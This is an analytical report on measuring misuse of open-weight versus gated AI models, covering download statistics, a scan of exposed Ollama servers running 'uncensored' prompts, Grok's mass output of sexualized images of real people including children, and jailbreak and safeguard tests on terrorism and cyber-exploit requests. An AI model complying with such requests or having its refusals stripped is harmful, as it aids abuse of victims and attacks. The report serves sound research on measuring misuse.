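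Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder, usually a small settings file rather than the weights. It also counts requests for information about a file that don't fetch the file itself. A program that checks for a new version each time it starts can therefore add a "download" every time. Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, nearly 12 for every registered Hugging Face user.

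That figure comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 mainstream open language models. It puts total downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, and describes errors in both directions. Bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, particularly for small models, so a download may represent no users. Another download may represent a million users, because a company or cloud service can download a model once and serve any number of customers from its own copy. The counts also miss users who get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

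Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal records to remove some of the noise from download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Old models still had suspiciously high counts. For instance, vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small, outdated model to test itself.

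To deal with this, they also calculated popularity using only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This is sensible for studying which models are currently popular, but it would leave out criminals who download older ones. Many of the most downloaded models in their data classify text or recognize objects in pictures and can't write a scam email, so the site's total downloads are far too large a denominator for misuse of text generation.

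Outsiders can't easily repeat the cleaning. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the ordinary download figures include repeat downloads by the same user. A publisher can buy anonymized logs that distinguish users, but only for its own models and as an add-on to an expensive plan.

Both teams defend downloads despite these problems. Longpre and colleagues consider their cleaned counts by far the most reliable measure available, and Lambert and Brand find that other usage data correlate strongly with raw download counts. That is a good reason to trust downloads for broad trends among open models, but it doesn't help much in a comparison with ChatGPT. That comparison requires the actual number of users, and two counts can be perfectly correlated even if one is a hundred times as large as the other.

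Even among open models, which one has the higher misuse rate can depend on whether we divide by downloads or tokens. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, far more than DeepSeek. But in the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Qwen's processed 5.6 trillion. Lambert and Brand explain that Qwen's downloads come largely from small models, whereas DeepSeek specializes in very large ones, which few people can run at home. If both had the same number of misuse cases, DeepSeek would have the higher rate per download and Qwen the higher rate per token.

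### Modified versions

Another approach is to count the versions of a model that people have altered for misuse and divide by all the versions on offer. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. For the denominator, *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. If "thousands" means 5,000, versions with disabled safeguards are about 0.2 percent of the total.

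This percentage describes the models that are available, most of which are rarely downloaded. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to the company. A single popular version without refusals could account for more misuse than thousands of obscure ones, so removing 99 percent of such versions might achieve very little.

How concentrated downloads are is less clear. Hugging Face states that the top 200 models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues, whose work it draws on, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face probably misreported the figure.

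The number of versions also depends on what counts as a descendant. Hugging Face lists more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and more than 200,000 tagged with its name. Lambert and Brand count only models with more than five downloads and exclude copies that only repackage a model for home computers. Spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

### The SentinelOne and Censys scan

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, is a rare attempt to measure both a numerator and a denominator for open-weight models outside the big platforms. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, to scan the internet for computers running Ollama. Ollama is a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting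 opens it to the whole internet.

Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 175,108 servers in 130 countries and observed them 7.23 million times. They saw 36 percent of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could use tools, which can let a model run code or contact other systems.

The researchers inferred possible misuse from system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, without seeing what people asked the models to do. MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, reports that they could read these prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud, harassment and, in some cases,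 CSAM.

About 2 percent of all the models observed therefore had a prompt that the researchers judged potentially harmful. The true share could be anywhere from 2 to 77 percent because of the hidden prompts, which create the same uncertainty as unattributed cases in an incident database. The 7.5 percent figure applies to the whole group only if the hidden prompts resemble the visible ones.

The evidence on removed safeguards is narrower. SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" prompts, which told the model to drop its restrictions, on at least 201 servers, or 0.11 percent of the total. If the researchers could read prompts on a quarter of the servers, as they could for a quarter of the models, the share among servers they could check is closer to 0.5 percent.

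SentinelLABS calls the 201 a lower bound. It counted only standard wording in prompts it could read, and someone who downloads a model with the refusals already trained away doesn't need a prompt to remove them. The number could also be too high as a measure of misuse, because a novelist or a security tester may want an uncensored model for legitimate work, and an instruction to ignore restrictions doesn't always overcome a model's training.

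The scan measured how many servers strangers could reach and how some of them were set up. The OECD's account of it, that criminals exploit thousands of open models, goes well beyond this evidence. A SentinelOne researcher did tell Reuters that some of the use was obviously criminal, but neither company published a count of crimes.

A comparison with gated models would need the same measurement for both kinds of model. Gated providers could count how many of their API customers write system prompts telling the model to drop its restrictions. Dividing that number by all API customers would give a share comparable to SentinelLABS's. A count of banned accounts wouldn't be comparable, because providers ban people for what they do with the model as well as how they set it up.

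### Why exposed servers are not typical

The scan could find only computers whose owners had opened Ollama to the internet, whether on purpose or by mistake. Someone who runs a model privately to write malware has good reason to keep the default setting, which leaves Ollama closed to the internet. The scan also missed companies that keep their models behind a firewall, and most hobbyists.

Scans of exposed servers could miss a lot of misuse if misusers are more careful than other people. Suppose 1 in 100 computers running open models is set up for misuse, but the owners of those computers are only a tenth as likely as other owners to leave them exposed. A scan would then find that about 1 in 1,000 exposed servers is set up for misuse, which is close to the share on which SentinelLABS found uncensored prompts. If misusers were as careless as everyone else, the same scan result would mean that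 about 1 in 1,000 of all computers running open models was set up for misuse.

The scan also covered only one program, Ollama. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the group that repackages models for LM Studio, a rival program, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. People who choose different software may well use different models for different purposes. Llama was the most common family on the exposed servers, whereas Qwen led in downloads and DeepSeek led in tokens on OpenRouter.

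Even the number of servers is uncertain. Scans like this usually tell servers apart by internet address, but home connections often change address. If the researchers used this method, they could have counted one computer several times, which would help explain why so many servers appeared only once. The number of users per server also varies, since a server may be used by one student trying a model for an afternoon or by a whole company.

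Exposure can also make misuse more common. Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can send it requests, and the owner pays for the electricity. Spammers can use the server of someone who has never misused a model, and the owner's system prompt wouldn't reveal this. Private computers don't carry this risk, so the misuse rate could be higher on exposed servers than on private ones, even if committed misusers keep their own machines hidden.

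## What does the evidence on sexual image abuse show?

Sexual images made with AI offer the best available test of whether people misuse open or gated models more. Hotlines, police and researchers can find images posted on forums or social networks without a provider's logs, whatever tool made them, whereas outsiders rarely see anyone ask a chatbot for a phishing email. Detection still isn't equal, because a gated service may also notice images that its users never share.

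Attributing an image to a particular model is harder. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that analysts at the foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. Metadata sometimes also names the model, but people can strip it out. In January 2026, an offender posted 16 images on a dark-web forum and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine, an image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the foundation could not verify the claim. By contrast, when people ask the chatbot Grok for an image on the social network X, Grok's own account posts the result, so everyone can see which tool made it.

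Police can sometimes identify the tool when they catch the person who used it. After Hugh Nelson was convicted in Britain in 2024, a detective said Nelson had turned photos of real children into abuse images with Daz 3D, a design program with an AI function. But there are too few cases like this to compare the misuse of open and gated models.

In June 2026, Stella Biderman, who heads the open-model research group EleutherAI, called CSAM the one clear case in which closed models are safer. Florian Brand, who also works on open models and co-wrote *The ATOM Report* with Lambert, offered Grok as a counterexample. Grok is a single model, though, and most of the evidence on it concerns adults, whereas Biderman's claim is about closed models in general and about children.

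### Child abuse material and open models

In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse material. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, a rise of more than 26,000 percent. The number of reports containing such material rose much less, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the 8,029 files came from those 491 reports, the average report contained about 16 files, so a few large collections could change the file total a lot.

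The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the video count also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. The count misses AI images that analysts record as photographs, an error that becomes more likely as the images become more realistic.

The IWF's totals don't show which tools people used, but its analysts call open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM, because these run on the offender's own computer without moderation. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on offer on one dark-web forum, some of which offenders had trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. Forum members advised one another against cloud-based tools such as Grok Imagine, for fear that the police could trace them, and some forums banned anyone who tried to use one.

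This is better evidence than a count of model names, because it shows what offenders share with each other and why. It also agrees with Casper and colleagues' finding that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. But the forum users object to remote servers rather than to closed weights, so an open-weight model behind a host's API would carry the same risk for them.

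Forum members are also a selected group. People who go to the dark web care more about anonymity than a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, and the teenager has little reason to post the result where IWF analysts look. The IWF sees some of these cases through Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. Digitally altered images, including those made with AI or "nudify" apps, featured in 21 percent of the reports to it. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which the IWF cites, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Asking children directly doesn't depend on what hotlines can find, but a victim often can't know which model somebody used.

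### Model-sharing sites

Data from Civitai, a website where people share image models, show some of the supply of open models for making fake images of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study, covers every model on the site tagged "Celebrity". It counts 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing image model, here to depict a particular person. A hobbyist can make one on a home computer from a modest number of photos.

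A model made to depict a celebrity can also produce ordinary portraits, so the researchers looked for signs of sexual intent. They hand-labeled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open model families, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. Of these, 257 (12 percent) had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because they depicted adult performers. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for, so the true share intended for sexual images could be much higher.

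Download counts don't show how many images people made. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the download sites can't provide statistics on the images, and that nobody else is likely to have such statistics, because people run the models on their own machines.

The Civitai data also provide little information about children. The researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM. People who want such models can get them from dark-web forums instead, so these results don't contradict the IWF's findings, and a count from a large public site can't test Biderman's claim.

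### Grok on X

The numbers for Grok are much better because its images on X are public. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress people in photos rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and, the following week, banned images of real people in revealing clothing.

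Several teams measured how many of the images were sexual. The New York Times journalists used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, did something similar for the research group AI Forensics with images from Christmas week, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a follow-up figure from after the restrictions. Finally, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied conversations from February and March. The results range from 65 percent to 3 percent:

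| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 20,000 images | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 20,000 images | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | 525,000 images | 41% |
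| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Images on X | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 50,041 conversations | 3% |

The three early figures are more consistent than they seem. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, so images of women in minimal attire made up about 43 percent of the whole sample, close to the Times's 41 percent. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

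Both the Times and CCDH estimated totals by multiplying the share of images that were sexualized by the number Grok had posted. The Times estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women. CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to 3,002,712 out of about 4.6 million. The method isn't precise enough to justify seven digits, but the sample was large enough to make chance a minor concern.

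The definition matters more, because CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing, including swimwear. The three million are not all cases of abuse, since a woman who asked Grok to show her in a bikini would be in the total. The total would also exclude requests to humiliate somebody without sexualizing them.

The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000, with a 95 percent range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud found 30 images of young people in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, which would scale up to about 7,000. The samples cover different days and the researchers used different criteria, so each estimate could be accurate for what it measured.

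Neither figure is a count of illegal images. Of the 16 images that the dark-web user attributed to Grok Imagine, the IWF judged three to meet the British legal threshold for CSAM and another eight to be "exploitative". CCDH's figure of 23,000 images is an estimate of everything one account posted that fits a broad definition, while the IWF's 8,029 files include only those that analysts found, recognized as AI-generated and judged to show realistic sexual abuse. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show that Grok produced more CSAM than open models did.

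### What share of Grok's use was abuse?

Fontana and colleagues come closest to measuring a real misuse rate. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Of these, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and the pictures could still be retrieved for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, so 42 percent of the flags were wrong.

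The researchers put the share of abuse at between 2.94 and 3.05 percent, depending on whether they count 57 requests in which users wrote as if they were the person in the picture and may have consented. The uncertainty is larger than this range because X or the users may have deleted pictures that were evidence of abuse. If all the conversations with missing pictures were abuse, the share would be 5.8 percent.

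The AI model may also have missed cases. The researchers tested it on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it hadn't. It caught about 98 percent of the real cases in that test, which means that people found roughly one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1 percent of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be almost 500 more cases, and the share would rise to about 4 percent.

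The rate of abuse here also depends on the denominator. The 1,526 cases were 3 percent of conversations with images but about 1 in 1,300 of all Grok conversations in the sample, because most conversations didn't involve images. The cases involved 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those who requested images. Nine of these users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so banning them could have noticeably reduced the number of cases while barely changing the share of users who misused Grok.

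The table's 65 percent and 3 percent figures are not comparable, because the first covers all sexualized images, whereas the last counts conversations, and only those with an explicit request involving a real person. The two measurements from AI Forensics use the same definition and show a fall from about half to below 10 percent. Most of this fall happened within two weeks, as X added restrictions. But AI Forensics also found that people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own website and app, where outsiders can't count them.

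Brand's counterexample therefore shows that keeping a model gated isn't enough to prevent this harm, since a company that controls every request can still allow abuse on a huge scale. It doesn't show that gated models in general are as bad as open ones for CSAM. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* notes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana far less visibly. Some of that difference may come from better safeguards, and some from neither tool posting its images on a public feed.

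The evidence from the dark web supports Biderman, at least for committed offenders. They prefer open models, train them on images of victims, and avoid Grok because they fear being caught. X's restrictions also show an advantage of gating, because nobody can restrict downloaded copies in the same way. But Biderman's "clear case" rests on analysts' observations of offenders' communities, not on a measured rate of misuse for either kind of model.

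### Apps in the Apple and Google stores

Many people who want to undress someone in a photo use an app rather than Grok or a downloaded model. For its January 2026 report, *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project searched the Apple and Google stores for terms such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. It identified 64 apps that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing, of which 55 were in Google's store, 47 were in Apple's and 38 were in both. The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million.

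Many of the apps behind the 705 million downloads are general tools for swapping faces or animating photos, so the total does not measure attempts to undress somebody. One dress-up app had over 10 million downloads. Its developer said it was never meant to undress anyone and strengthened its filters after the investigation. An app with ready-made templates for removing clothes had a little over 10,000 downloads. The dress-up app therefore accounts for almost all of the two apps' combined downloads.

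Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported 483 million downloads. That is a third lower than the earlier figure, but the investigators tested a different set of apps, and download totals are cumulative, so the difference doesn't show that use fell. They tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms and found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women. These shares apply to search results for such terms, not to the stores as a whole.

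The investigators could see what an app did but usually not which model it ran on. In one case, they could tell because a message warned that xAI, the company behind Grok, might process the user's images. The app produced a topless picture, and its developer confirmed that it used Grok but said he hadn't known it could make such images. Grok's own app refused similar requests in the same investigation, so a misuse rate for Grok would depend on whether it covered Grok's own app, other apps that use the model, or both.

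For most of the apps, the model remains unknown, so their downloads don't belong to either side of the comparison.

### Uploaded or generated?

Online companies in the United States must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, and the number of these reports with a link to generative AI has risen spectacularly. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the totals as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But most of the reports from 2025 have nothing to do with anyone generating an image:

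| What the reports from 2025 concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Using AI on a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
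| Other uses, such as exploitation through chats | Over 3,000 |

Amazon had been scanning its models' training data by comparing the files' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images. A match in a training set is a reason to remove the file, but it involves no misuse of a model. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, explains that the confusion arose because NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used for training data, uploaded files, text prompts and generated images.

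In the first half of 2025, Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with this box checked, or 78 percent. Newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of large amounts of AI-generated CSAM, but Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag any possible match, which produced a high percentage of false alarms, so many of the files may not have been CSAM. The head of NCMEC's tipline called Amazon "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

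Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain for 2025. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024, so the other AI-linked reports numbered between about 36,000 and 67,000 that year. They rose roughly six- to elevenfold, compared with 22-fold for the headline total. Even this rise could come from more companies scanning more uploads, rather than from more people generating images.

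The 7,000 reports of generating or possessing AI-made CSAM are about 0.5 percent of the 1.5 million. That is a minimum, because some of the reports that were unclear or about altered files probably also involved generated images. Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labeled only about 11,000.

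Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows why it matters whether somebody uploaded an image or generated it. The company filed 15,079 reports with NCMEC from January to June 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84 percent) were hash matches to known material, and another 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown CSAM. Anthropic describes both as ways to detect CSAM "that users may upload". A newly generated image would not match anything in a database of known ones, so these reports don't count images that Claude made.

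Uploading such a file to a chatbot is still serious and may be an attempt to misuse the model. But the report doesn't show where the file came from. Someone could make an image with an open-weight model and upload it to a gated service, whose operator would report it. A comparison of companies' NCMEC reports would count this as a gated case, even though an open model made the image.

### What follows for the comparison

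The total number of cases is known only for Grok's public images, and only roughly. Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, but open models could easily have produced more over a longer period. People using the celebrity models on Civitai would have matched Grok's total if they had made just one sexual image for every five downloads, but nobody knows whether they did.

No two channels have comparable rates either. Fontana and colleagues provide a rate for Grok on X, but there is no equivalent for ChatGPT, the apps or models that people run at home.

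The evidence on the severity of each case points more clearly toward open models. The custom models that analysts found on the dark web let offenders make new abuse images of real victims, whereas many of the Grok images showed adults in revealing clothes. The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos it found in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos, although it didn't separate the AI videos by tool. Harm also depends on who sees an image. Bouchaud found that nearly all the people who summoned Grok in a reply did so under someone else's post, which put the image in front of the victim and the victim's followers.

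The speed of the surge on X suggests that Grok added to the harm rather than just replacing other tools. The number of images rose 14-fold in nine days, and it is unlikely that so many people had been making similar ones elsewhere the week before. It is harder to tell whether the drop after the restrictions reduced the overall harm, because nobody tracked whether the same people moved to Grok's private app, a nudify app or an open model.

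## Can safeguard tests stand in for records of misuse?

Even for sexual images, which outsiders can often find, nobody has comparable misuse rates for two channels. Safeguard tests seem to avoid this problem. Researchers send harmful requests to several models and count how often each one helps. They know the denominator because they sent the requests. They can also send every model the same requests, and they see every answer, so the count doesn't depend on a company searching its logs.

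The result is a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. If an open-weight model complies with 40 percent of them and a gated model with 10 percent, that doesn't show that people misuse the open-weight model four times as often, because these are shares of the prompts that the testers chose, not of the requests that people make.

### How the choice of prompts affects the result

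A compliance rate is a weighted average over the types of request in the test:

compliance rate = sum of (share of prompts of each type × compliance with that type)

How readily a model complies with each type of prompt is a property of the model, but the testers decide how many of each to include.

The pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark shows how much that decision matters. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of technology, ran it in 2026 on 23 open-weight models and four gated ones. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses to text prompts covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organization's list. They asked each question once and didn't follow up, so they treat the results as lower bounds.

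The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. If 90 percent of the prompts had been about explosives and the rest about planning, the overall compliance rate would have been about 25 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would have been about 62 percent. Nobody knows which mix is closer to what terrorists ask. Changing the wording of prompts without changing their technical content also raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

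The failure rate also depends on what counts as compliance. The models fully refused 57 percent of the prompts, so the rate is 43 percent if anything short of a full refusal counts. This includes the 15 percent of all responses in which a model warned about the danger and then provided the content anyway. The rate falls to about 33 percent if a response must also give real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

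These totals mostly describe open-weight models, which were 23 of the 27. Third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two of them, and these altered versions complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, the two altered versions account for about seven of the 43 percentage points.

Among the unaltered models, openness was a poor predictor of safety. Anthropic's gated Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best, with the open-weight MiniMax close behind. With only about 90 responses per model, chance could move a model's rate by as much as ten percentage points either way, so the exact order means little. The results still count against the idea that open-weight models, as released, always comply more with harmful requests. But the two altered versions show that users can modify open-weight models to comply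 more.

### Tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 comparison found a much larger difference. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 3 percent after 100 failed attempts and 0.3 percent after 1,000. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a service that receives a million similar attempts would have about 3,000 successes. Even so, a gap between 3 percent and 64 percent would be far too large to be explained by chance.

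The attacks were simple, so the test is better evidence about casual misusers than about experts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers more ground on the gated side. It reports a test of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. The testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts using four families of automated attack, and the models resisted most of them. The testers had every apparent success judged a second time, a sensible precaution because an answer can look like compliance without containing anything useful.

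A model's safeguards can be weak because the model is easy to trick or because its developer never trained it to refuse the request. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the second problem in GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, but the model was potentially harder to trick than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. GLM-5.2 would therefore have looked relatively safe in a test of trickery alone but unsafe in a test of plain requests for exploits.

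CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. That isn't clearly a fault, because students and doctors ask sensitive questions too. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, so a compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

In computer security, the two kinds of request overlap so much that the developer has to decide where to draw the line between them. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, it listed the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers were and were not meant to prevent. A tester who draws the line elsewhere will count some of Anthropic's deliberate choices as failures. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating the severity of a bypass, which a simple count of successful bypasses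 does not measure.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Whether a model complies with harmful requests is separate from whether it is capable of carrying them out. Two Anthropic models come close to a controlled experiment on the difference. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Mythos is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organizations. The two should have much the same hacking ability, but ordinary customers get Fable 5, which refuses hacking requests.

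In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models trailed the best gated ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months. The estimated gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model to an earlier gated model with similar results, then counted the months between their releases.

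The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks. One of these has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

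AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it tested models on fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the networks had no defenders, so finishing more steps there doesn't guarantee success against a real company.

The estimate was also not a forecast, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that the gated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the first test afterwards, a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes. The open model Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 targets, while the best gated models succeeded on an average of 20. The newsletter took this as a sign that the alarm over open models might be greater than the threat warrants.

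But tests of a different model, GLM-5.3, were less reassuring. Its developer, Z.ai, reported that it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Counting a single success is a lenient way to score a model, but an attacker who keeps trying may need only one.

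None of these measurements shows how much help an ordinary criminal would get from a gated model. For the Kimi K3 evaluation, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. A gated model can therefore be more capable than an open one but less useful to a criminal.

Z.ai's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the safeguards would have to be. If GLM-5.3 never refuses and a gated model as capable as Mythos 5 blocks a random share of the same tasks, the gated model becomes less useful than GLM-5.3 once it blocks more than about 30 percent of them. At that point, Mythos 5's score of 78.0 would fall to about 54.4, which is GLM-5.3's score. If Claude's safeguards work nearly as well in practice as they did in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 would be much more useful to an ordinary attacker despite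 its lower ability.

AISI's gap in months is better suited to estimating roughly how long defenders have before an ability that exists only behind a company's safeguards becomes available without them.

### With the host's filters or without?

An open-weight model's safeguards can depend on where it runs. Z.ai describes three layers of protection for GLM-5.3 in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026): systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, but it can verify users only on its own service, not on a private machine.

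Testers should therefore match the setup to the channel they want to describe:

| Channel | What to test |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The model with all the developer's filters and account checks |
| A third party's service | The model with that host's filters, separately for each host |
| Downloaded weights, casual user | The weights as released |
| Downloaded weights, determined user | A version with the refusals removed |

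Testing a model without filters is right for private copies, but it underrates a host that screens requests carefully. Testing only the developer's service overlooks the private copies. Z.ai could get an excellent result by making its filters as strict as Anthropic's, but those filters wouldn't affect people who run the weights themselves.

AISI didn't test open-weight models through their developers' own services, so its finding that refusals were barely an obstacle doesn't apply to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's chatbot. The Kimi K3 evaluation was published before the weights were released, so it could cover only a hosted version.

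A single figure for "GLM-5.3" would have to average all four rows, weighted by how many would-be misusers choose each one. Nobody knows those numbers, so it is more honest to publish the four results separately.

### From a test result to harm

To get from a compliance rate to an amount of harm, we need several more numbers:

harmful cases = people who try × share who get help × share whose output works × share who then cause harm

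A safeguard test helps to estimate only the second of these. The others can easily outweigh it, as an invented example shows:

| Invented figures | Gated service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get help | 2% | 80% |
| Share whose output works | 50% | 25% |
| Share who then cause harm | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful cases | 50 | 20 |

The open-weight model is 40 times as likely to help, but the gated service is involved in more than twice as many harmful cases. The two would be involved in the same number if 2,500 people tried to misuse the open-weight model instead of 1,000. That could easily happen, because people who want to commit crimes have a reason to choose the model that helps them, and they could learn which one that is from a published test.

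The number of people who try is the least known of the four, and price probably affects it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 made security researchers worry that advanced AI hacking was becoming much cheaper and more accessible. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

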